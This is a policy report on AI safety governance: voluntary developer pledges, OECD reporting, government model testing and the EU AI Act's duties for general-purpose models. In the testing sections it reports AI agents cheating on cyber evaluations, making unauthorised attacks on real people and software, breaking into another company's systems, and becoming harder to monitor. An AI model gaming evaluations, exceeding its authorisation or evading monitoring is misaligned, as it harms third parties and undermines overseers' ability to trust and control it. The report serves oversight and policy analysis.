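Developers had made similar promises to the US government before Seoul. Seven companies signed voluntary commitments at the White House in July 2023, eight more followed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The eight commitments included having people attack a model to find its weaknesses, protecting its weights and labelling AI-generated content. The Seoul signatories repeated all eight, almost word for word, in a list of "current best practices", so evidence on the White House commitments also applies to that part of the Seoul text.

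Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping those promises. Six of the companies belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six scored at least 66%, while the other ten scored 60% or less and averaged 40.7%.

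The record on the Seoul frameworks looks similar. All six of those companies published one, compared with six of the other 14 signatories.

The data can't show whether joining the association makes companies keep their promises. Its technical guidance may help, but the same six companies also signed the White House commitments in the first round, and most of them are very large. Either fact could also explain their record. Inflection AI, the seventh company in the first round, was never a member. It scored no more than 60% and has published no safety framework. Both studies also rely on public documents, which a large company with a policy department will find easier to produce.

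AI executives signed an accord in Washington in September 2026. Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) reports that it was described as "morally binding", so it is also soft law.

### The New Delhi commitments

At the New Delhi summit, developers made two promises that have little to do with dangerous capabilities. India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced them on 19 February 2026 as the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The first is to improve understanding of how people use AI through what he called "anonymised and aggregated insights" (LatestLY, *Ashwini Vaishnaw Announces New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments*), in order to inform policy on jobs and other issues (ThePrint, *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'*, 2026). The second is to test models in more languages and in the settings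 where people use them. Indian developers such as Sarvam and Soket joined the global companies in making the commitments (Outlook Business, *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'*).

Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) calls the two promises "a pair of safety commitments". The first is useful mainly to labour ministries and economists. The second is partly about safety, because a safeguard that works in English may fail in Hindi, and a company that tests only in English won't find out.

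As Vaishnaw described them, both promises are easy to keep. A developer could claim to have kept them after publishing one chart of what people ask its chatbot and testing the chatbot in one more language. Neither promise gives a developer a reason to delay or change a model.

### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security focused again on severe risks. It came out of a meeting that President Macron hosted at the Élysée Palace on 9 November 2026. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, about 50 people attended, including the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic. Governments and companies signed the same text, so the developers agreed to the parts about them.

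The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) gives the first list of signatories. It lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs, Synthesia, Sakana AI and Domyn) and four civil-society groups, including SaferAI and LawZero, an AI safety organisation led by Yoshua Bengio. A day later, the list in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omitted Sakana AI without explanation.

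The United States, China, Google and Meta did not join. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, so his government knew what it was declining. Amazon, NVIDIA and xAI are on neither list. Only five of the 20 Seoul signatories appear on either list: Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Some of the other listed companies do work far removed from frontier AI development, such as Synthesia, which makes videos with AI presenters.

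News reports summarised the developers' main promises as independent testing, early warning and shutdown. The wording of each is weaker than the summary.

Developers promised to "support the evaluation of models by qualified independent evaluators", but only where this is "appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer that has never let outsiders test its models could cite the last phrase in its defence. Earlier, at Bletchley, four developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had yet to give the UK's institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. When Computer Weekly asked the British government whether voluntary commitments were enough, it replied that the Seoul agreements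 "speak for themselves".

The signatories said they were "committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems". But they only recognised "the value of strengthening existing reporting arrangements" for serious incidents, and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. No company promised to report a particular kind of incident to a particular authority, or by a set deadline.

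The shutdown promise is the firmest of the three. Developers committed to set up "fail-safe mechanisms" that can stop any model operations "within their control", including during training and internal use. *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (Scott, 2026) describes this as a commitment to shut systems down when things go wrong. But the companies promised only to have the mechanisms, and didn't specify when they would use them.

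The mention of internal use is still a real addition, because OpenAI had not released the agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems. Both companies signed the Call. The words "within their control" exclude models whose weights a developer has already published, since copies then run on other people's computers. The signatories acknowledged that users can remove safeguards from those models, but made no specific promises about them.

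Two other promises got less attention. Developers committed to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, without the earlier qualifier "where appropriate". All the signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardised format, which would let outsiders compare models, but they haven't yet agreed on a format or set a date for one.

The companies also promised to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise. Where such a standard is already law, they have to comply anyway. Elsewhere, the promise requires nothing of them until a government adopts a standard.

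Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, considers the Call weak, and notes that it contains no shared limits on risk. That description of the text is correct. The signatories cite the Seoul commitments as groundwork, but they did not repeat the promises to set thresholds and to hold back a model that crosses them. On the most severe risks, developers therefore promised less in 2026 than they had in 2024.

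The Call's signatories also committed to "a common framework for the evaluation and risk management of frontier models". This framework could eventually include the missing limits, and governments would help write it, whereas in Seoul each company was left to write its own. That would be a large improvement, but the Call sets no deadline for it.

### Which promises a company can break

All three pledges address developers, so they differ mainly in how precise they are.

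| Promise | Could an outsider show that a company broke it? |
|---|---|
| Seoul: publish a safety framework by the Paris summit | Yes, because the document either exists or doesn't |
| Seoul: give public reasons for changing its approach | Yes, by comparing versions |
| Seoul: do not develop or deploy a model whose risks stay above the thresholds | Only if the company sets measurable thresholds and publishes its results |
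| New Delhi: share insights into use, test in more languages | Hardly, because almost any effort would count |
| Paris Call: disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks | Partly, since a missing report is visible but a concealed risk isn't |
| Paris Call: support independent evaluation | Hardly, because the company can call an evaluation inappropriate |
| Paris Call: have a way to shut models down | Not without access to the company's systems |
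| Paris Call: publish evaluation findings in a standardised format | Yes, once a format exists |

Outsiders can most easily check the promises about documents. A company can keep the two clearest Seoul promises by publishing a framework and explaining its revisions, even if the framework requires very little of it. The promise that would limit what a company builds is much harder to check, and its meaning depends on thresholds that the company sets.

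None of the pledges makes anyone responsible for checking whether companies keep them. METR, SaferAI, the Future of Life Institute and academic researchers have done some of this checking on their own initiative. They can read what a company publishes and ask it questions, but they can't require it to answer. xAI answered the Future of Life Institute's survey for earlier editions of the index but not for the 2026 edition.

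The pledges also carry no penalty for breach. Mistral missed the Seoul deadline and still had no full safety framework in July 2026. Four months later it signed the Paris Call, which praises the Seoul commitments.

A law can add the penalty that the pledges lack. California's allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues point out that it isn't yet clear what would count as a violation. Such fines also make precise promises riskier, and a developer that wants to avoid them can keep writing what it "may" do instead of committing to do it.

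## Company reporting and government testing of models

Outsiders who want to know whether a developer keeps its pledges mostly have to rely on what it chooses to publish. Governments have tried to improve on this without passing laws. The G7 had the OECD write a questionnaire for companies to describe how they manage risk, and several governments founded institutes that test models, usually with the developer's cooperation.

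### The Hiroshima principles and code of conduct

The G7 launched the Hiroshima AI Process at its May 2023 summit in Japan. By the end of that year it had produced guiding principles for everyone who designs, deploys or uses advanced AI, and a more detailed code of conduct for developers. The code, the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, offers "voluntary guidance" to companies that build the most advanced systems. Its 11 actions include identifying and reducing risks, reporting publicly, helping people recognise AI-generated content and developing technical standards.

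The code addresses developers directly but not very precisely. Organisations "should follow these actions in line with a risk-based approach", so each company decides how much its own risks require. The code has no equivalent of the Seoul promise to hold back a model whose risks stay above a threshold.

In March 2024, G7 ministers meeting in Trento agreed to find ways of monitoring whether companies apply the code. The UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) explains that the ministers gave this job to the OECD. The OECD tried out a questionnaire that summer and opened it to companies in February 2025.

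### What companies report

The first version had 39 questions in seven sections. Companies explained how they test for risks, secure their systems, document what their models can and can't do, handle incidents and label AI-generated content. The last two sections covered safety research and benefits to society. Companies answered in their own words, at any length, and could describe a single model or the whole organisation.

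The framework is open only to organisations based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the related Global Partnership on AI, or that has endorsed the OECD's AI recommendation. China meets none of these conditions, so the Chinese companies that build the best open-weight models cannot take part.

Nineteen organisations had reported by early May 2025. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among them, along with several telecommunications companies and a preparatory school. Amazon, Meta and xAI are not on the list. The total reached 25 by the end of 2025 and had not changed by early May 2026, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page by CAIDP, a civil-society group that supports the process. Some companies may have been waiting for the second version, which came out later that month.

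| | First version, February 2025 | Version 2.0, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 39 open questions, the same for everyone | Tick-boxes plus written answers, adapted to the organisation's role |
| Intended participants | Organisations developing or deploying advanced AI | The same, with more effort to attract small firms |
| Reports | 25 in 2025 | 31 between June and September 2026 |
| Large AI developers | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI reported | Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI pledged to report |

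### What the answers are worth

The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?*, published in September 2025, analyses the first 20 reports. Many organisations described increasingly sophisticated ways of finding and reducing risks, including adversarial testing, and the larger technology firms tended to describe more advanced practices (OECD, 2025). Because these findings are based on what companies wrote, the larger firms may be more careful or may have more staff to complete the form.

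Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, reviewed 24 reports, interviewed people involved and collected 110 survey responses. They found the reports hard to compare. The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one mainly described its models. Some wrote as developers and others as businesses that use AI. A customer would have trouble telling from these reports which of two companies tests its models more thoroughly.

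Bogen and colleagues also found that answering the questions can push a firm with immature processes to improve them, and can get departments of a larger firm to share information. This is probably the framework's most direct influence on conduct. But the evidence comes largely from the participants, and Bogen and colleagues think that public reporting is unlikely to ensure good risk management on its own.

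Companies have other reasons to take part. Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 of the first 19 organisations, and the OECD's *The HAIP reporting framework* describes five audiences that companies had in mind, including international bodies and policymakers. The researchers also proposed scoring or ranking the reports, which would have made them much easier to compare, but the proposal met with objections.

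Hersey (2025) noticed in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* that companies cited EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI. The "Brussels effect" is the tendency of companies to follow EU rules well beyond Europe. If it explains some of the companies' answers to the voluntary questionnaire, those answers partly reflect the effects of binding law.

The reporting framework's biggest weakness is that nobody verifies the answers. OECD staff check that an organisation is eligible, that it has answered every question and that its links work, but they "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions", according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. Each organisation attests that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge.

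The OECD may remove an organisation from its web page for giving inaccurate information, acting inconsistently with its report or failing to report for more than a year. The last rule is easy to enforce because the OECD knows when each report arrived. The other two depend on someone discovering the problem, and no one is assigned to look for it. Removal is also a small penalty, since the OECD says that being listed is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance.

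### The 2026 reporting round

The OECD launched version 2.0 of the reporting framework on 28 May 2026. More than 50 organisations had already promised to complete it, according to the OECD (2026). Google and Anthropic, which both reported in 2025, were not among them, though they could still send in reports. Most of the organisations on the list, such as the Paris transport operator RATP and the online retailer Zalando, do not build frontier models.

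By the end of September, 31 reports had come in, so at least 20 of the organisations that had promised to report had not yet done so. The OECD originally asked for reports by 1 September for its next full analysis, but its *Inside AI risk management*, published on 23 November, gives a cut-off of 15 January 2027.

The tick-boxes have made it possible to count practices. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, published on 1 December, reports that 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy AI agents. Twenty of those 26 report specific ways of identifying the risks of agents, but only eight describe assessing the whole system, including the tools, data and other systems an agent can reach. Assessing the whole system matters because a model that is fairly harmless in a chat window can do a lot of damage when it has access to someone's passwords.

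These counts are more useful than the 2025 essays because regulators and customers can now see which practices are common and which are rare. But ticking a box is even easier than writing an essay, and outsiders still can't tell whether a company's method for identifying the risks of its agents works.

### How the testing institutes began

A government tester can examine the model itself rather than rely on the developer's claims about what it can do. The UK launched the first AI safety institute around the Bletchley summit, and the United States announced its own the same week. In April 2024 the two governments agreed to test models together. The blog of the UK institute, AISI, lists joint pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November and OpenAI's o1 in December.

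Also in November 2024, nine countries and the EU met in San Francisco to form the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which had been planned at Seoul.

The word "safety" has since disappeared from all three names. In February 2025 the UK renamed its body the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, not on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its new mission is to be industry's main contact in government for voluntary testing, to examine risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to assess foreign AI systems. The department also told it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. By February 2026 the network was calling itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement,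 Evaluation and Science.

When CAISI, the American agency that tests companies' models, was renamed, it also took on the job of defending those companies against foreign rules. It will probably be reluctant to give a foreign regulator findings that could support a case against an American developer. But it continues to test models, and in July 2026 it and the UK institute published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, which found that the model trailed the leading American ones in cyber capability.

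The network has mostly worked on how to measure AI systems. Members ran a joint exercise on testing agents in July 2025, covering leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. In 2026 they published their areas of agreement and open questions on evaluation, and met in Seoul in July to continue outlining best practice. Common methods would let one country rely on another's results and spare developers several incompatible sets of tests, but they don't determine what result should keep a model off the market.

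### How a voluntary test runs

Only the developer of a closed model can provide access for pre-release testing, and three of the four companies that promised this access at Bletchley were slow to provide it. Access has since improved. AISI has continuing voluntary arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic, expanded its partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and began one with Microsoft in May 2026. It had studied more than 30 frontier systems by December 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

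The institute then tests what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold up. It may ask the developer for a version with the safeguards switched off, because refusals would hide what the model can do. Its experts test the safeguards by trying to get around them. A model can have a dangerous capability and still have effective safeguards, so the capability alone doesn't show that the public product is dangerous.

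The testers then give the developer their findings, ideally early enough for it to fix weaknesses before the launch. The developer decides what to change and when to release the model. The findings are published last, often only in part. The institute did not name the models it had tested in its first technical results, in May 2024, but it now regularly does.

Anyone can download and test open-weight models, unlike closed ones. In July 2026 the institute reported that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro had about the same cyber capability as closed models released four to seven months earlier. But once the weights are public, a developer can't recall the copies, even if the test results are bad.

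### Two reports from December 2026

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) shows the value and limits of this arrangement. The institute built a simulated company network with good security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, broke into it without human help in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

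The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that his team had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The result agrees with OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cyber capability, the highest level in its safety framework.

The task was easier than a real attack because the network had no active defenders and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) points out that the models also ran with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results don't describe the public product. Nobody can use this test to compare OpenAI with its rivals, because the institute has so far reported results only for OpenAI models.

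The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra over four days in mid-November, before the model was public. OpenAI launched it within about a week and disclosed its Critical rating at launch. The institute published its results roughly two weeks after the launch. The institute had no power to delay the release or to require OpenAI to show that its safeguards were strong enough. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, can compel a developer to allow an evaluation.

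The results were still useful to people other than OpenAI. After they were published, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their defences immediately. Published tests can therefore reduce harm by warning those the technology might affect, even if the developer does not change its behaviour.

Developers often use one AI model to monitor another's actions and the reasoning it writes as it works, so that they can step in before an agent does harm. The institute's second report, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026), found that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening across the industry. The technical version, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected when it warned of the problem in May.

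An outside tester is well placed to notice such a trend because it sees unreleased models from several companies. But the problem is harder for a developer to fix than a single flaw, because keeping models easy to monitor could reduce their performance, and a company that did so alone might fall behind its competitors. The institute can recommend that all companies do it, and in October 2026 it said it would work with industry on technical best practice, but it can't make any company follow its advice.

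### Limits of the tests

Government tests have technical weaknesses too. In July 2026 the institute reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations, which makes scores harder to interpret. It has also shown that a model's measured capability rises when testers let it use more computing power, so a model that fails a test may succeed for an attacker who gives it more computing power than the testers did.

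The tests can also be dangerous. During one of the institute's cyber evaluations in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute disclosed the incident and later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had tried to attack software that other people rely on. It has since tightened security and says more work remains. A company could reasonably cite this incident when deciding how much access to give a government. But the incident also shows why outside testing is needed, since the agents misbehaved while specialists were testing them for problems.

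Another possible problem with voluntary access is that a company might withhold its next model from an institute that embarrassed it. The December reports are some evidence against this, because the institute published a very unflattering comparison of new models with old ones. In September it had also reported that GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. But outsiders can't see whether the institute left anything out.

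### Whether tests have changed models

The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) states that the institute is helping companies find and fix vulnerabilities before their systems come into wide use, but gives no examples. OpenAI and Anthropic gave some in September 2025. OpenAI wrote that CAISI had found flaws in ChatGPT agent that could have let an attacker take over the computer session the agent was using, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. It also said it had changed its safeguards against biological misuse after receiving more than a dozen reports from the UK institute. Anthropic wrote that one of the government testers' attacks had led it to restructure its safeguards rather than just block that attack.

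This is better evidence of influence than exists for any summit declaration, because the companies linked particular findings to particular changes. The accounts are the companies' own, and each company had an interest in appearing cooperative, but admitting a serious flaw does not obviously help sell a product. The companies also had good commercial reasons to make these changes. Developers don't want to sell an agent that strangers can hijack, so they will usually welcome a free report of the flaw. A finding that called for a long delay would be a much harder test of the voluntary system, and neither company described one.

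Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI stepped up testing of its safeguards because it could not rule out, from its own preliminary evaluations, that the model had reached the Critical level for a dangerous capability. This was months before the UK institute published its results.

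## EU law on general-purpose AI models

Developers of general-purpose AI models have had legal duties in the EU since 2 August 2025, whereas they can ignore the OECD's questionnaire or refuse a testing institute access to their models without breaking any law. A general-purpose model can do many tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products, so the term covers every frontier model and many smaller ones. Chapter V of the AI Act requires developers to document these models and, for the most capable ones, to look for and reduce risks of large-scale harm.

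### Which companies have duties

Article 3 of the Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The definition sets no numerical threshold, and critics called it vague, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

The European Commission published its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) two weeks before the duties began. Under the guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it can produce language, or turn text into images or video, and if its developer used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP) to train it. One FLOP is a single calculation, such as a multiplication.

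That is roughly the computing needed to train a model with a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on a large amount of data. The guidelines' eight example models have between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters and took from 7.5 × 10²² to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP to train, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. A model that can only play chess or transcribe speech does not count as general-purpose, however much computing its developer used.

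The duties fall on the "provider", the company that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. A company can put a model on the market by offering it for download, through an online interface or inside an app. The duties apply whether or not the company charges for the model. A provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU.

A company that adapts someone else's model becomes a provider only if the changes take more than a third of the computing used for the original training, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Even then, the company usually has to document only its own changes.

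The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the Commission enforces the Act according to its own reading, so a developer that disagrees has to be ready to go to court.

### What developers must document

The European Commission's *Article 53* gives the official text of four basic duties. A developer must:

- keep technical documentation of the model up to date, including how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the AI Office on request
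- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own duties under the Act
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect when rightsholders have refused to let others mine their work for data
- publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content, using a template from the AI Office

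Developers have to publish only the summary of their training data. In the template, they describe their main collections of data and list the internet domains they took the most data from. They don't have to name individual works, so a novelist can't learn from the summary whether a developer used her book.

These duties don't limit a model's capabilities. A developer with a dangerous but fully documented model could still comply with Article 53.

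### The threshold for systemic risk

The more demanding duties cover only models with systemic risk. A model qualifies if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundred times the threshold for general-purpose models (European Commission, *Article 51*). In 2024, such a training run cost tens of millions of euros and only a handful of companies developed such models, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

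A developer can estimate the computing for a training run with a standard formula:

**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

Tokens are the words and word fragments in the training text. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters (10¹¹) on 15 trillion tokens (1.5 × 10¹³). The main run takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 10% below the threshold of 10²⁵. But the developer must also count the computing used for later training and for generating its own private training data, including data it discards. If these add 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁵ and the law presumes systemic risk.

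The Commission accepts estimates that are wrong by up to 30%. A developer that reports 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP may therefore have used as much as 1.17 × 10²⁵, so companies close to the threshold have some room to report a figure below it when their actual use is above it.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Companies allocate computing power before a large training run starts, so those that follow this rule will often notify the Commission before the model has been trained.

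A developer can argue that its model is not among the most advanced despite the computing power used to train it. The developer has to prove this, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards have made a powerful model harmless, because the model still poses risks that the developer has to keep assessing.

Computing power is an imperfect measure of danger, as the Commission acknowledges, but a developer can calculate it in advance and can't easily dispute it. Its main weakness is that better training methods produce the same capabilities with less computing. Developers can also train a small model to imitate a large one, a technique called distillation, without having to count the computing that went into the large model. A distilled model could therefore be very capable and still fall well below 10²⁵ FLOP.

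The Commission can place a general-purpose AI model in the systemic-risk class on its own initiative or after an alert from the EU Scientific Panel. It must also change the training-compute threshold for that class when technology makes this necessary. The threshold was still 10²⁵ floating-point operations in the official text as of July 2026. According to Recital 111, in the copy published by Mishcon de Reya, capability tests should supplement the threshold.

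### Extra duties for the most capable models

Besides evaluating their models, developers must assess and reduce systemic risks in the EU, including risks that come from developing a model, according to the copy of Article 55 on artificialintelligenceact.eu. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" and protect the model and the physical equipment it runs on against attack.

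The Commission interprets "serious incident" broadly to include deaths, serious damage to health or property, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It also counts serious security breaches, such as someone stealing a model's weights or the model itself copying them out of the company's systems.

The duty to manage risk lasts for a model's whole lifecycle, which in the Commission's view begins with the main training run. Later training by the same company counts as part of that lifecycle, so a developer can't treat a new version as a separate model.

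| Duty | Ordinary general-purpose model | Open-source model without systemic risk | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the AI Office | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| EU representative, for developers outside the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy and training-data summary | Yes | Yes | Yes |
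| Notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

### Drafting the Code of Practice

The Act uses terms such as "adequate" cybersecurity, which give engineers very little guidance, so it provides for a code of practice, a voluntary document with specific measures that developers can follow to show that they meet their duties. Thirteen independent experts wrote it, with input from more than 1,000 participants, including developers, academics, rightsholders and civil-society groups, according to Portugal Global's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. The experts produced three drafts and missed their original deadline of May 2025, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*. The final version came out on 10 July, 23 days before the duties took effect.

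The biggest argument during the drafting was over which risks developers would have to examine. The first draft, from November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, alongside dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. In the third draft, from March 2025, the experts kept a compulsory list of four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
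- loss of control over a model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

They moved threats to fundamental rights to a second list, which developers only had to consider. Civil-rights groups protested, as did several members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the Act.

The final text is a compromise. Developers must always assess the four risks, but they must also search for others, including threats to fundamental rights, and manage any other systemic risk they find. This addresses concerns about discrimination better than the third draft did, but each developer still judges whether a threat to rights is large enough to count as a systemic risk.

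### What the Code requires

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) has three chapters. The transparency chapter provides a standard form for documenting a model. Under the copyright chapter, developers promise not to get around paywalls when they collect data, to obey the machine-readable signals websites use to refuse collection, to keep their models from reproducing protected works, and to give rightsholders a contact for complaints.

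The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. It turns much of what companies promised at Seoul into a way of complying with the law. A developer writes a safety framework and sets levels of risk that it will not accept. Before releasing a model, the developer evaluates it against those levels and may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. It then reports its evaluation and safeguards to the AI Office.

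The Code is much more precise than the Seoul commitments in some places. A developer must make an initial report within two days of learning that its model may have seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, and within five days for a serious security breach. It must normally use qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched for evaluators and found none. An outsider with access to the records could easily check whether a developer had met the reporting deadlines.

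But the developer still decides how much risk is acceptable, as it did under the Seoul commitments. A regulator now receives the developer's reasoning and can challenge it, which is a big improvement. The public sees much less, because the developer must publish summaries of its framework and reports only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

### What signing brings

Developers can choose whether to sign the Code, but they must comply with the Act either way. If a developer signs, the Commission mainly checks whether it follows the Code, and may treat this as a reason for a lower fine. The Commission expects developers that don't sign to explain their methods, for example by comparing them with the Code. It warns that these developers may receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

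The Code doesn't give signatories immunity. Following it creates no legal presumption that a company complies with the Act, whereas following formal European standards will. For the first year, the AI Office promised to assume that signatories were acting in good faith if they had not carried out every commitment immediately.

Euronews reported 26 early signatories of the Code on 1 August 2025. The Commission's list had 21 in September 2026, so at least five of the early signatories are no longer on it. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed the whole Code. No Chinese developer was on the list, though Chinese companies have the same legal duties if they offer their models in the EU.

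xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It supported that chapter's aim but said that other parts of the Act and the Code would badly harm innovation, and it called the copyright rules an overreach. It must show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties.

Meta refused to sign the Code at all. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. Ten months later, Meta was still the most prominent developer outside the Code, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026).

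Kaplan was partly right about the Code's reach. The Code is far more detailed than Article 55, and even a company that rejects it may have to compare its own methods with it. But Article 55 would be harder to follow without that detail, and the drafters stated that the Code creates no new legal obligations. Meta's refusal to sign probably increased its uncertainty, because it now has to persuade the Commission that its own approach is adequate.

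### The timetable and the 2026 amendments

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed a large part of the AI Act, but not the duties of model developers. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the Commission gained enforcement powers over those developers.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
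| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties, including with fines |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems for making sexual images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material; machine-readable marks on the output of generators released before August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Models released before August 2025 must comply |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment, postponed from August 2026 |
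| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, postponed from August 2027 |

Lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties because the technical standards were late and many national authorities were not ready. They did not change the 10²⁵ threshold, the notification rule, the duties in Articles 53 and 55, the Commission's powers over model developers or the maximum fines. They also kept the August 2027 deadline for older models. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* concludes that the amendments do not suspend or defer the duties for general-purpose models.

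The only change to Chapter V concerns codes of practice. The Commission could previously approve a code through a legal act that would give it "general validity" across the EU. Lawmakers removed this power, reasoning that codes have limited legal effect and don't need such approval. The Commission must still publish its assessment of whether a code is adequate. The amendment changes almost nothing for companies that signed the Code, but it removes one way the Commission might have extended the Code to companies that rejected it, such as Meta.

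The rest of the amended Act still affects most developers, because they also sell products built on their models. The AI Office alone now supervises most of these products, even when a different company in the developer's group makes them. The bans on sexual images also apply to a general image generator if it can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material and lacks adequate safeguards.

In the first year that the duties applied, the AI Office could only receive developers' notifications and hold "technical compliance dialogues" with them about how they assess and reduce risks, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. The Commission says that these dialogues remain the Office's preferred tool and that the Office will use its formal powers where dialogue is not enough.

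### Complaints from industry and civil society

Many companies thought the EU was moving too fast. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause on major parts of the Act, complaining that EU rules were unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex. The Commission refused, and Mistral signed the Code anyway. Google also signed, but warned that the Act and the Code could slow the development of AI in Europe and expose trade secrets.

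The companies were right that three weeks is very little time to study a long technical document and change how a laboratory works. But the Commission couldn't fine anyone for another year, and companies have two years to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. Lawmakers later agreed that the high-risk rules were more burdensome than expected, but they blamed delays with standards and national authorities, not the content of the rules.

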